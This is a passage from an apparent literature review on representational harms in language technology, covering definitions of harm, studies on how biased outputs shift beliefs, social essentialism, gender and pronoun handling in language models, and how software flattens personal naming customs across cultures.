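These definitions sometimes give surprising results. One dataset for detecting harmful text includes a remark comparing women to Ferraris, which the speaker admires but will never get. The dataset's creators classed it as neither stereotyping nor demeaning. Corvi and colleagues class it as both, because it presents all women as unobtainable and reduces them to objects.

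Corvi and colleagues also rearrange Katzman and colleagues' list. They treat reification as an illocutionary effect of the three types of speech act, and being denied self-identification as an illocutionary effect of assigning someone to a group. Katzman and colleagues thought that such denials could add up to stereotyping or erasure, but Corvi and colleagues reject that causal order. They add that a system can assign a person to a group without stereotyping anyone. Name-based inference consists of such assignments, so on this account a wrong guess about one person's gender is not automatically a representational harm.

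Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is limited to particular outputs. They leave patterns across many outputs and differences in performance to later work, although many complaints about names concern such patterns.

### One name badge, three verdicts

Suppose a conference uses software to guess a title from each guest's first name. The software can print only "Mr" or "Ms", and it prints "Ms" on the badge of Robin, who is non-binary.

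On the behaviour account, the software's design makes it harmful. The software has no title for non-binary people, which erases them. It also reifies gender by assuming that there are two genders and that names reveal them, and it gave Robin no say. Some of these faults remain even when the guess is correct, because printing "Mr" for a man called John rests on the same assumptions.

Chien and Danks would need to know how the badge affected people. Robin might spend the day upset, or might find it funny and cross out the title. Colleagues who read the badge might start to think of Robin as a woman. If nobody's thoughts or feelings changed, the software was badly designed but did no representational harm on this occasion.

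The speech-act analysis is less clear. The locution is "Ms" followed by a name. A reader takes it as a statement that Robin is a woman, and its illocutionary effect is to deny Robin the chance to self-identify. But the badge doesn't rank women below men or state that non-binary people do not exist. The missing option is visible only on the registration form or across hundreds of badges. Corvi and colleagues could reply that their category of erasure includes failing to recognise a person or group, which would cover the badge. If so, almost any misgendering of a non-binary person would entrench a hierarchy, which is hard to reconcile with their view that assigning people to groups need not entrench one.

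### A wrong label that nobody sees

Now suppose the conference never prints the badges. The database stores "female" next to Robin's name, but no program uses the entry and no person reads it.

On the behaviour account, a system still seems to be at fault even without a reader. Katzman and colleagues say that a system can deny people self-identification without their knowing. They also suggest that one sign of reification is a system encoding gender internally when nobody intended it to apply gender tags. But they worry about tags mainly because people read them and learn from them what is important. That reason for calling the behaviour harmful no longer applies when there is no reader, even though the behaviour is the same.

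On Chien and Danks's account, the label has caused no representational harm, because it has not changed what anyone thinks or feels. A harm may begin if Robin later requests a copy of the data and finds the entry.

Corvi and colleagues face the same tension here as with a deleted CV score, because they hold both that entrenchment happens at the moment of output and that meaning depends on uptake. Uptake seems to be the more basic commitment, since entrenchment is supposed to be the effect of a speech act and there is no speech act without a reader. The more consistent answer is therefore that the unseen label entrenches nothing.

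Some readers will still feel that the label is unjust to Robin. Gautam and colleagues follow the philosopher Joel Feinberg in describing harm as a setback to someone's interests, and a person could have an interest in accurate records even if nobody consults them. But it seems more natural to say that the label wrongs Robin, or creates a risk of harm, than that it has already harmed Robin.

A small change to the example brings the accounts closer together. Suppose the organisers use the stored labels to publish a report that 40% of speakers were women and 60% were men. Robin's label is still hidden, but anyone can see totals that count nobody as non-binary. Katzman and colleagues would call this erasure. It also fits the speech-act definition, because the report presents gender as simpler than it is. Chien and Danks would find harm if readers came to believe what the report implies, or if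 non-binary speakers felt excluded by it. Similarly, in research that uses first names to count women, few people usually see the individual labels but many read the totals.

### The source cited for the claim

Gautam and colleagues cite only the paper by Chien and Danks for their claim about erased identities and flattened naming customs. The claim's phrase "essentialist categories" appears there in a table summarising how other researchers have described representational harm. The row containing the phrase combines the use of such categories with the reification of social groups. It cites seven papers, including the one by Katzman and colleagues, and lists image captioning, cropping and tagging as applications. A separate row on hierarchies and marginalisation cites three papers, on image tagging and story generation, and neither row mentions names.

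Chien and Danks compile the table partly to criticise its contents. They object that descriptions of harm in terms of reification or hierarchy point to an association between outputs and social problems, "with the causation left implicit". Such descriptions do not establish whether an output causes inequality or merely reflects it. On the definition they prefer, reinforcing a category would count as a harm only if it showed up in somebody's beliefs or feelings.

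The citation therefore supports the reading that researchers count the reinforcement of essentialist categories among representational harms, but not the reading that mishandling names produces this reinforcement. The wording allows both because the citation comes directly after the list of what representational harms include. Tracing the claim back to Katzman and colleagues does not supply evidence for the second reading, because they argue from concepts and examples and do not test how tags affect people.

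### Whether biased output changes what people believe

Experiments on people can supply part of the missing causal evidence. Most use pictures and focus on gender. *Representativeness and face-ism* describes an early example from 2015, in which Kay and colleagues found that image search results could shift people's estimates of the share of women and men in an occupation by about 7%.

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, found larger effects for jobs that people knew little about. They searched Google Images for "person" in 37 countries, and later in 52, and found a higher proportion of men in the results from countries with greater gender inequality. They also showed 130 people in the United States image results for four obscure jobs, including peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). Men made up 90% of the people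 pictured for some jobs, roughly as in the results for "person" from Hungary or Turkey, and half for others, as in Iceland or Finland.

Participants judged a woman more likely to hold the job 31% of the time after seeing the male-dominated results, compared with 58% after seeing the balanced results. They were also more likely to choose the woman from a pair of job applicants after seeing the balanced results. In a statistical analysis, their changed picture of who does the job accounted for about two-thirds of that difference.

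However, the male-dominated results did not detectably change participants' initial assumptions. Most already expected these workers to be men, and the balanced results changed their minds. This is a problem for a definition of harm that requires a change, since keeping a biased belief in place is much of what people mean by entrenching it. In a follow-up with 137 people, male-dominated results moved assumptions further towards men. The shift was about a third as large as the shift towards women after results showing 70% women.

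Gender associations with familiar occupations appear harder to shift. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that 423 Americans completed. One group looked up 22 occupations on Google Images and another on Google News, and both uploaded a description of each occupation. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples. Everyone then rated the occupations on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The image group's ratings were on average 0.06 further from neutral than those of either other group. That is small compared with the difference between the uploads, where the pictures were 0.42 more gendered than the texts.

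The people who read news texts did not differ measurably from the control group, so results for pictures may not carry over to language, although the texts also contained less gender information. Guilbeault and colleagues also tested implicit bias by measuring how quickly people associated men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group still showed more bias than the control group three days later. The team calls these results suggestive because researchers dispute how reliable such tests are.

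Wang and colleagues found no clear change in beliefs. They asked 600 people to imagine that a page of search results came from their own phone's photo album. Some saw errors that fit a stereotype, such as photos of women wrongly tagged as containing an oven. Others saw the same error on photos of men, or a neutral error, such as a bowl wrongly detected in photos of women. The researchers then measured participants' beliefs and attitudes and had them tag and caption images. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found none of the significant differences they had predicted. They suggest that the effects may be too diffuse and slow for a short experiment to detect, but the result is equally compatible with there being little effect.

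*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 782 people in total. Participants looked at strangers' faces and chose the character traits that fitted their first impressions, first alone and then with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI but that the researchers had prepared in advance. In two of the experiments, GPT-3.5 had written descriptions built around the chosen traits. Stereotypical advice made people's choices more stereotypical, while advice that contradicted stereotypes reversed their initial bias. Bare recommendations had more effect when they reinforced stereotypes than when they challenged them, but GPT-3.5's fuller descriptions made the challenging advice more persuasive. Participants could see the advice as they chose, so they may have been following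 it without changing their general beliefs about men and women.

Biased software can also pass a bias on to new users. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people showed a slight bias when judging whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad on average. A neural network trained on their answers exaggerated the bias, and people who then worked with the network became more biased themselves. This did not happen when people interacted only with other people. The task concerned emotions rather than social groups, so the study shows a possible mechanism for representational harm but not the harm itself.

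The experiments make it plausible that outputs can change which jobs or traits people associate with a group, especially when people have weak prior beliefs or are asking for advice. None of the experiments showed participants labels inferred from names or measured whether they came to see gender as more natural or fixed.

### Hurt feelings and permissible harms

An output can hurt people without changing their beliefs. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues asked 100 people to rate how personally harmful they found different errors, from 0 to 9. Women rated errors that fit a stereotype 1.06 points higher than neutral ones. The difference for men was 0.18, too small to distinguish from zero. A study of 300 people found differences of 0.67 points for women and 0.33 for men. Participants rated errors that researchers showed them, and people may feel differently when their own phone makes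 one.

A finding from the larger study complicates any account based on feelings. Participants, especially men, tended to be more bothered when software wrongly put something like lipstick on a man than on a woman. Wang and colleagues suggest that this reaction may reflect a sense of threatened masculinity or hostility towards transgender people, and argue that, if so, developers should give it less weight. Deciding whether to act on the upset that questionnaires record therefore takes a moral judgement.

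Chien and Danks reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They accept that some representational harms may be morally permissible. Suppose a chatbot asked to describe a computer scientist always describes white or Asian men. If its developers make the answers more varied, men may become less likely to picture themselves in the job, which is a harm by Chien and Danks's definition. But men had no legitimate claim to an advantage that came from past bias. Chien and Danks therefore compare harms with a moral baseline (what people are entitled to) rather than with the status quo.

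Their case about pronouns is less convincing. They imagine a company whose chatbot tends to use the wrong pronouns for its users, and suggest that forcing the company to change this might infringe its freedom of expression. That could matter if the company were expressing a view about gender. But if the wrong pronouns are just errors, letting users state their own would be a small burden on the company and would not stop it from saying anything.

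They also argue that an unflattering association can be acceptable in itself. Depicting less-educated people as less creditworthy may fairly describe the present economy, and it could help officials design policies that widen access to credit. Removing the association from a lending system could even harm people who then received loans without the support they needed.

Katzman and colleagues argue that tags can do harm even when each one is correct, as when software describes men by their professions and women by their looks. Much also depends on how people use accurate information. A table recording that most people called Maria are women describes a naming custom, and a historian might have good reason to use it. But printing "Ms" on the badge of everyone called Maria makes a claim about each person, and that claim will be false for some of them.

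## Essentialist categories: what it means to treat a group as fixed

Social essentialism is the belief that members of a social group share an inner nature that is fixed and explains what they are like. A table showing that most people called Maria are women is not essentialist, because it neither explains the pattern nor implies that these people have anything else in common. The claim that mishandled names do representational harm relies on essentialism in its second step, where software presents social categories as fixed.

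### What essentialists believe

Psychologists often test for essentialism with stories about babies who grow up among strangers. In *The Essential Child* (2003), Susan Gelman describes asking young children about a baby kangaroo raised by goats, and they mostly expected it to hop. Other researchers asked about a baby boy who grew up on an island with only women, and young children likewise tended to expect him to like what boys like. People can reason this way without knowing what the inner nature consists of, though they may later attribute it to blood, genes or a soul.

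Haslam, Rothschild and Ernst showed in *Essentialist Beliefs about Social Categories* (2000) that essentialist beliefs have two independent parts, based on ratings of 40 social categories on nine features. The first is the belief that a category is a natural kind, with a sharp boundary, a biological basis and unchangeable membership. The second is the belief that its members are alike, so that knowing someone's category tells you a lot about them. Someone could therefore believe that membership in a group is fixed without believing that its members are alike, or the reverse.

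The three psychologists also called the second cluster "reification". AI researchers use that word differently, to mean treating a human-made category as a fact of nature. The rest of the discussion uses their definition.

Essentialism is less consistently harmful than critics of technology tend to assume. Haslam and colleagues found that participants rated lower-status groups as more uniform, especially when they also saw those groups as natural, but found no simple association between essentialism and prejudice. In later research on attitudes to gay people, Haslam and Levy found that people who believed sexual orientation can't change tended to be less prejudiced, while those who believed in a sharp line between gay and straight people tended to be more prejudiced.

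### How a sentence can pass essentialism on

A generic sentence makes a general claim without saying how many cases it covers. "Insects have six legs" is true of nearly all insects, while "mosquitoes carry malaria" is true of fewer than 1% of mosquitoes, yet both sound acceptable. In *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024) used language models to estimate which quantity word would best fit generics that people had written online. "All" and "most" were each the best fit for about 40% of them, and "some" for about 18%. Readers have to guess how many cases a generic covers, and earlier experiments suggest they tend to overestimate.

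*Cultural Transmission of Social Essentialism* (Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek, 2012) tested how generic statements about a group affect beliefs about its members. The study used a picture book about an invented group called Zarpies, who differed in race, sex and age so that nothing visible united them. Each Zarpie had an odd trait, such as a fear of ladybugs. Some participants heard generic sentences ("Zarpies are scared of ladybugs"), while others saw the same pictures but heard about one individual at a time ("This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs"). Four-year-olds and adults who heard the generic sentences became more inclined to treat Zarpies as a distinct kind of person with shared, inborn traits.

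The researchers then tested the reverse effect by leading some parents to believe that Zarpies were a fundamentally distinct kind of people. These parents used more generics when they talked through the book with their children. Essentialist beliefs can therefore lead people to use more generics, which spread those beliefs.

This is the nearest thing to direct evidence for the second link, because it shows that wording alone can change how people think about a category. Later researchers have questioned how far the change goes. Noyes and Keil argued in *Generics Designate Kinds but Not Always Essences* (2019) that a generic signals that a category is worth generalising about, but leaves open whether the explanation is biological or social. Hoicka, Saul and colleagues (2021) also tested invented groups and found that generics led people to generalise but not to essentialise. The philosopher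 Sally Haslanger's account would fit mixed results. In her view, "women are submissive" only suggests that something about women's nature makes them so, and a listener who has another explanation can reject the suggestion.

The Zarpie result also applies more naturally to language technology that produces generics, such as a chatbot that writes "non-binary people feel ignored," than to technology that doesn't, such as a database that stores "female" beside a name.

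### Categories that people make

If social categories have no inner nature behind them, it may seem to follow that they are unreal. Two philosophers explain why it doesn't.

Ian Hacking argued that classifying people differs from classifying rocks because people can react to the label. Around 1970, a few American psychiatrists began diagnosing multiple personality. Patients learned what the diagnosis involved, and more of them developed the symptoms. Early patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17, and doctors had to revise their description of the condition. Hacking called this a looping effect. Applying a category to people can make it describe them better, and an essentialist could easily mistake the better fit for proof that the category was natural all along.

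Haslanger holds that gender and race are real social positions. In a 2000 paper, she defines a woman, roughly, as someone whom society subordinates because of bodily features that others take as signs of a female role in reproduction. This definition doesn't depend on any inner nature, but the position still affects pay, safety and much else, and a person can't leave it by ceasing to believe in it. Katharine Jenkins replied in 2016 that the definition leaves out trans women whom others don't perceive as women, and that gender as identity needs its own account. Their disagreement parallels the difference between the gender strangers assume from a name and the gender its bearer would state.

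### Using, stereotyping, reifying and essentialising

These four things often happen together, but they are separable. Nationality gives a fairly neutral set of examples.

| What someone does | Example |
|---|---|
| Uses a category | Counts how many residents hold Finnish citizenship |
| Stereotypes | Believes that Finns are reserved, perhaps because of how they grow up |
| Reifies | Sorts everyone who died before 1700 into today's nations, as if those had always existed |
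| Essentialises | Expects a baby of Finnish parents to grow up reserved even if a Brazilian family adopts her at birth |

A person can believe the stereotype but attribute the trait to schooling. A genealogy program can reify nations without attributing traits to anyone. Someone can be convinced that Finns share an essence without knowing how it affects their behavior.

For *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues, 2026), annotators read 496 hateful messages in English and found a stereotype in 476. They classed 339 of the stereotypes as claims about a group in general or most of its members, 47 as claims about every member without exception, and 89 as claims that a trait is inherent, biological or fixed. Even in this sample of hate speech, fewer than a fifth of the stereotypes were openly essentialist. But the 339 include generics, so if Rhodes and colleagues are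 right, readers may form essentialist beliefs from many messages that don't express one.

Terminology obscures this difference. Corvi and colleagues use a definition under which any stereotype "essentializes" its targets, so all 476 messages might count. Evidence of stereotyping in this sense is not evidence that anyone thinks a group's nature is inborn.

### Gender in research on biased language systems

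Essentialism in language technology is best documented for gender. Os Keyes has described a "folk" model of gender with three parts: everyone is a man or a woman, nobody can change which they are, and the body determines it. Software that infers gender from names or pronouns relies on at least the first part.

Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, checked whether researchers who study gender bias hold the same model. They read 126 papers collected in mid-2020, then a random sample of 50 newer ones.

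| How the paper treats gender | First round (126) | Second round (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Considers only men and women | 118 | 41 |
| Assumes an essential difference between them | 12 | 1 |
| Doesn't clearly define gender | 62 | 24 |
| Includes non-binary people in theory and method | 1 | 4 |

About 90% of the papers used a binary model, as did all the methods that assigned gender by first name. But Devinney and colleagues labelled only 13 papers essentialist. Researchers can use two categories for convenience without believing in two natures, and many of these researchers said so. Around a fifth of the first group and a third of the second acknowledged that gender isn't binary, usually in a footnote or a remark about limitations. One pair of researchers assumed two genders "to be compatible with existing datasets" and added that they weren't rejecting non-binary gender.

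Researchers who use two genders only for convenience may still reify the categories, because a convention copied from one dataset to the next comes to look like a fact about people. The survey also found papers in which the folk model of gender affected the analysis. Three of them treated "he gave birth" as meaningless, nonsensical or biologically inaccurate, although some trans men give birth. A widely used method for removing bias from word embeddings was designed to keep the analogy "she is to ovarian cancer as he is to prostate cancer", which was classed as appropriate.

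Calado (2025) argues in *Some Myths About Bias* that adding a third gender to such methods would not be enough, because the problem is the habit of thinking in pairs. The first myth is that bias is categorical, something a single score can show to be present or absent. In one study of word embeddings, names that appeared often had more pleasant associations than rare names. A pleasantness score therefore can't distinguish a group that people insult from one they seldom write about, and the two problems need different remedies. The second myth is that bias is zero-sum, so that fairness means symmetry. The debiasing method above moves "babysit" until it is equally far from "grandmother" and "grandfather". This treats men and women as equal opposites, which hides the difference in power between them, and leaves out everyone else. Calado makes a conceptual argument with no new measurements, but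 identifies a real oddity in this technique, which needs a fixed line between masculine and feminine words before it can remove any bias.

### What language models have learned about gender

In *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) tested the associations made by 16 models, including versions of GPT, Llama and Mistral. They gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "The person who has testosterone is", and recorded the probability it assigned to endings such as "a man", "a woman" and "nonbinary". For comparison, they used 47 random nouns unrelated to people.

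Most of the models tied "man" and "woman" to the expected bodily features, and larger models did so more strongly. Some models also assigned a higher probability to the random nouns than to words such as "nonbinary", "transgender" and "genderqueer". In a further test using sentences about illness, most models associated these words with mental illness.

The first result is weaker evidence of essentialism than it looks. A model could learn to connect "uterus" with "woman" from accurate text, because most people who have one are women, and a strong association doesn't mean the model rules out exceptions. The comparison with random nouns is more informative. If a model assigns a higher probability to an irrelevant noun than to "nonbinary" in a sentence about a person, it has hardly learned that "nonbinary" describes people, which is close to literal erasure.

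Pronouns allow a more practical test. In *MISGENDERED* (2023), Hossain, Dev and Singh gave models a person's name and pronouns, then a sentence with a pronoun missing. The models chose correctly 34.2% of the time for singular "they" and 7.7% of the time for neopronouns, which are newer alternatives such as "xe" and "ze". Including twenty worked examples in the prompt raised the figure for neopronouns to 64.7%. Those models are long out of date. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) used an extended version of the test on systems including GPT-4o and Claude 4, and found large improvements for "they" but inconsistent results for neopronouns. In September 2026, *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* still listed gender-neutral pronouns among the things models struggle with, citing work from 2023 to 2025.

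These errors need not come from anything like a belief about gender. Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) found that models mostly repeated a pronoun correctly in the next sentence, although less well for "she", "they" and neopronouns than for "he". When the researchers inserted one sentence about somebody else with a different pronoun, accuracy fell by 34 percentage points on average. That suggests models were often copying a recent pronoun without keeping track of whose it was. Models also have fewer examples to learn from when a pronoun is rare. Neither explanation lessens the harm to the person misgendered, but the remedy would be more examples and better tracking, whatever the model has learned about men and women.

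Pronouns may also get more attention than they deserve. *Queer NLP*, a 2026 survey of 86 papers by Weber, Wang and colleagues, found that the field concentrates on pronouns and stereotypes partly because they are easy to test with current models. About 77% of the papers dealt with English, and few involved the people they were about.

### Models that make groups more uniform than they are

Companies and social scientists have begun to replace survey respondents with language models that play a person of a given age, race or gender. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared such answers with those of 3,200 people in the United States. The study covered 16 identities, including Black women, baby boomers and people with impaired vision, and used nine open-ended questions on topics such as immigration or what it is like to belong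 to the group. Each group and each of four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small open models, all run in mid-2023) supplied 100 answers per question.

On almost every measure, the models' answers varied less than people's. When the team sorted the answers into five options, the two GPT models tended to use only three of them across a hundred attempts. Asked about life as a non-binary person, models repeatedly described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, while one human respondent described using both "he" and "they". Increasing the randomness of GPT-4's output made it incoherent before it became as varied as people's answers.

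Wang and colleagues partly blame training that rewards models for producing likely text, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a model that perfectly matched its training text would reproduce its rare answers as well as its common ones. Their more convincing explanation is that online text seldom records who wrote it, so a phrase like "a blind person" leads the model to what others write *about* blind people. When models were asked about belonging to the group, the answers they gave as a person with impaired vision were closer to sighted people's imitations than to the answers of people with impaired vision in 18 of 24 comparisons. For Black men and women, replacing the label with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the answers closer to what group members said.

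Studies from 2026 suggest that the problem persists in newer models, though they describe it in conflicting ways. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, used two large surveys and four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60–69% among simulated ones. The more capable models were no better. Chen and colleagues present this as the opposite of flattening, because the models exaggerated the differences between groups.

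The two findings are compatible because making a group's members more alike is enough to make group membership explain more of the variation in answers. Suppose that differences between groups contribute 1 unit of variation to an answer, and differences among people in the same group contribute 9. Group membership then explains 1/10 of the variation, or 10%. If a model keeps each group's average but shrinks the variation within groups from 9 to 0.6, membership explains 1/1.6, or about 63%. Chen and colleagues found that the models also stretched the gaps between groups two- to fourfold.

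Other results differ on the gaps between groups. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that simulated answers were often nearly the same for groups whose members had answered quite differently. An experiment by Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, may explain the discrepancy. They showed abstract art and inkblots to people and two smaller models. Some described what they saw, and others predicted what a group such as men or women would see. The experiment then tested whether a classifier could identify the group from the answers.

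When people described what they saw themselves, the classifier told the groups apart little better than chance, at 46–60%. When they predicted what a group would see, it reached 57–79%. When GPT-4o mini answered as a man or a woman, the classifier could barely separate the answers (51%), but when the model predicted what men and women would see, accuracy rose to 85%. For predictions about introverts and extroverts, it was 99.9%. The same model can therefore blur the differences between groups or exaggerate them, depending on whether the prompt asks it to answer as a member or to describe one. In both cases, its answers varied less within each group than people's did.

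The most consistent finding is that models understate the variety within groups. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a very large study in which simulated people varied less than their real counterparts on 154 of 164 outcomes. This finding concerns only the second cluster of essentialist beliefs described by Haslam and colleagues, that members of a group are alike. None of these studies shows models presenting membership as inborn or unchangeable, and none measured how the models' answers affected readers' beliefs.

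### Whether reification is a harm or a consequence

Katzman and colleagues count reifying as a harm in its own right, whereas Corvi and colleagues treat it as an effect of stereotyping, demeaning or erasing. This disagreement affects what an auditor looks for.

For Katzman and colleagues, the categories a system offers can be enough to show that it treats a group as fixed, as when a photo-tagging system includes a list of races. Perfect accuracy can also be evidence. If nobody can determine gender from appearance, a system can only get it right every time on a test that assumes appearance reveals gender. The same reasoning would apply to a tool with a perfect score for inferring gender from names. Corvi and colleagues look for utterances instead, and a list of categories that nobody has used yet is hard to treat as an utterance.

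The sentence "Everyone belongs to one of five races" contains no insult and attributes no trait to anybody, so it looks like pure reification. Corvi and colleagues could classify it as erasure, because it makes a social hierarchy look simpler than it is. "Race is in the genes" is harder for them to classify, because it doesn't reduce the number of groups or rank them. They would probably have to call it stereotyping, with genes as the mark of a true member, but few people would use the word that way. Their scheme can cover such cases only by broadening its other categories, which is a reason to keep reification separate.

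They are right, however, that a system seldom reifies a category on its own. It usually does so through a label, a menu or a generalisation. "Reifying" can also mean either that a text presents a category as natural or that a reader comes to believe it is. An auditor can find the first by inspecting the text, but detecting the second requires experiments like the one with Zarpies. In that experiment, generics encouraged the belief and the belief encouraged generics, which suggests that neither comes first.

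Reification probably does not always do harm. Katzman and colleagues condemn it because it helps keep some groups below others. Believing that left-handers are a natural kind is unlikely to have that effect today, and research on attitudes to gay people suggests that treating a trait as fixed can even go with tolerance. The objection to reifying a category is therefore strongest where doing so supports an existing hierarchy.

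### Whether recognition needs fixed categories

Critics of essentialist software want it to recognise groups it now ignores, but that requires categories. A survey with no option for non-binary people can't count them, and an audit that doesn't record race can't find racial bias. Removing a category to avoid reifying it, as with gender tags on photographs, can erase the people in it. Some accessibility researchers recommend physical description as a neutral alternative to identity labels. According to *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, few had tested whether such descriptions carry gender associations.

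Gayatri Spivak gave the best-known defence of deliberately treating a group as if it had an essence. In a 1985 essay she discussed historians of colonial India who wrote as if peasants and other subordinate groups had a single consciousness. She didn't think they had one, but she read the assumption as "a strategic use of positivist essentialism in a scrupulously visible political interest". On this view, a group may present itself as unified for a political purpose, provided that everyone can see what the purpose is. Within a few years Spivak had stopped using the phrase, complaining that people quoted it to justify plain essentialism and forgot that the use was meant to be strategic.

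Alison Stone argued in 2004 that a strategy based on women's unity works only if women have enough in common, so it still relies on the factual claim that its supporters had set aside. Iris Marion Young had suggested one way out in *Gender as Seriality* (1994), using Sartre's example of people waiting for a bus. They form a collective because of where they stand and what they need from the bus company, and they may share nothing else. On this account, women are a group because of how rules, jobs and expectations position them. A researcher can count such a group, and its members can organise, even if they have no common nature.

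Nancy Fraser, whose earlier work set recognition beside redistribution, came to argue in *Rethinking Recognition* (2000) that demands for recognition often reify the identities they defend. Such demands put pressure on members to conform, hide disagreements inside the group, and let its more powerful members define what counts as authentic. She proposed that people instead ask others to recognise each person's standing as a full partner in social life, and treat misrecognition as an institutional rule or habit that denies someone this standing. The remedy then depends on the obstacle, and may require an institution either to acknowledge a difference or to stop insisting on one.

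Axel Honneth objected that this neglects the injury to a person's sense of self that makes disrespect hurt. Fraser replied that an unjust rule is unjust even if it doesn't bother its victims. Her approach has a practical advantage for software, because a designer doesn't have to settle what a family's culture really is to find out whether a form stops someone from registering a child.

The objection therefore shows that recognition needs categories, but not that they must be fixed. It also does little to justify automatic labelling. Spivak's strategists chose their own category, were open about their purpose, and could drop the category afterwards. When a program guesses a customer's ethnicity from her surname, she has no choice and often isn't told, and the guess may stay in a database long after its purpose has ended.

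Caplan, Chakraborty and Goldwasser (2025) give an example of a less essentialist use of group categories in *SPLITS! Flexible Sociocultural Linguistic Investigation at Scale*. They grouped Reddit users by the communities in which they posted, and checked the groups against posts in which people stated their own identity. They dropped a planned Korean group because it failed this check. Among Black users, features of African American English appeared in 3.16% of posts about hip-hop but 0.33% of posts about professional life. The category helped to show that its members write differently in different settings, contrary to the essentialist assumption that a group's traits are fixed.

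Even here, the groups in the data probably look more uniform and more distinct than they are. To be confident that users belonged to a group, Caplan and colleagues kept those who posted most, and most widely, in communities devoted to that identity. People for whom being Black, Catholic or Jewish is a minor part of life are the hardest to detect this way.

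## How naming customs vary and how software flattens them

The way software stores names can make people look more alike than they are, even before the software infers anything about them. A web form with one box for a first name and one for a last name suits most people in Britain or the United States, but it suits most Icelanders less well. Every program that later handles the name has to work with what the form recorded.

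### Parts, order and forms of address

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published *Personal names around the world* (Ishida, 2011), a guide to naming customs for people who build forms and databases. Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hungarian names put the family name first. Vietnamese names do too, but the Vietnamese use the given name even on formal occasions, so the former prime minister Nguyễn Tấn Dũng is Mr Dũng. A program that correctly identified his family name could still wrongly greet him as Mr Nguyễn.

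Icelanders usually have a patronymic where an English speaker would expect a surname. The singer Björk Guðmundsdóttir is Guðmundur's daughter, and her father, Guðmundur Gunnarsson, is Gunnar's son. Björk wouldn't normally expect anyone to call her Ms Guðmundsdóttir, and Icelandic telephone directories list people by given name. In the Malay name Isa bin Osman, "bin" means "son of", so the polite form is Mr Isa, and "Mr Osman" would be his father. Many other people in Malaysia, Indonesia and southern India have only a given name.

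Spanish speakers commonly have two surnames. In one of the guide's examples, María José Carreño Quiñones takes Carreño from her father, Antonio Carreño Rodríguez, and Quiñones from her mother, María Quiñones Marqués. Any siblings would have the same two surnames, but neither parent does. Brazilians may have three or four surnames, typically with the mother's before the father's.

### What names mark and when they change

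Russian surnames and patronymics mark sex, so Boris Nikolayevich Yeltsin's wife was Naina Iosifovna Yeltsina. In the South Indian name Madurai Mani Iyer, the first word is a town, the second is the given name and the third is a caste. Many Sikh men are named Singh and many Sikh women Kaur, but many Hindus are also named Singh. Arabic names can record birth order indirectly. In the W3C's example, a man is called "Abu Karim", meaning "father of Karim", after his first-born son.

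Names can change during a person's life. A man may become Abu Karim when his son is born, although some childless men and even children have "Abu" names too. A Malay woman called Zaiton who marries Isa may stay Zaiton or become Zaiton Isa. Gautam and colleagues add adoption and gender transition to the reasons people change names, and note that colonial governments forced some Indigenous people to take Western ones. People can also have several names at once. Thais generally use nicknames in informal settings, often one with family and another with friends. These usually have no connection to the official name; the former prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra, for example, is also called Maew.

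The same name can follow different customs in different places. In Germany, where the state regulates given names closely, a court had to settle the use of Andrea and Nicola. In China, some people have English words such as Cloud, Billboard, Shooting or Pray as names. A researcher counting how often "Cloud" occurs as a name in Chinese-authored English text therefore has to distinguish the name from references to weather and cloud computing.

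### Common names and rare names

The Chuukese custom of giving every child a unique name is an extreme case, but many names are rare even where most people share a few common ones. Weitman's *Some Methodological Issues in Quantitative Onomastics* gives a fuller breakdown of the Israeli registry, which then listed about 4.6 million people.

| First names | Share of different names | Share of people |
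|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 bearers (658 names) | Under 1% | 73% |
| More than 100 bearers, including the row above | 2.93% | 91% |
| 10 or fewer bearers (91,774 names) | Just over 90% | 3% |

If a program handled every name with more than 100 bearers and failed on all the others, it would score 100% on a test restricted to those common names. It would score 91% on a test that picked people at random from the registry, and about 3% on a test that picked names at random from a list of distinct names. All three scores are correct, but only the second shows that the program fails about 414,000 people. The third shows how few of the country's different names it can handle.

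Weitman's count somewhat overstates the number of rare names, because the registry's staff had not merged spelling variants. Some variants were clerks' mistakes, and others came from the registry's software. Its forms had no space for a middle name, so parents who wanted one wrote it beside the first name, and the computer counted the combination as a new name. The programmers had also cut names to seven letters, and occasionally five, which turned Trumpeldor into "Trumpel". Weitman merged nearly 10,000 such variants for his own study but kept Robert and Roberto apart, because parents may have a reason for choosing one over the other.

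### What each processing step discards

Suppose María José Carreño Quiñones registers at a hospital outside the Spanish-speaking world. Her name might go through the following steps, though real systems skip or reorder some of them.

1. The form asks for a first, middle and last name. The clerk enters "María", "José" and "Carreño Quiñones", or perhaps makes Carreño another middle name. The database keeps all the words but loses the fact that María José is one given name, or that Carreño is a surname.
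2. An older program strips the accents and stores "Maria Jose Carreno Quinones". In Spanish ñ is a separate letter, and replacing it with n merges different surnames, such as Peña and Pena.
3. If a name is in another script, somebody has to romanise it, which means rewriting it in Latin letters. María José's name needs no romanising, but a Chinese patient's name loses its characters and usually its tones.
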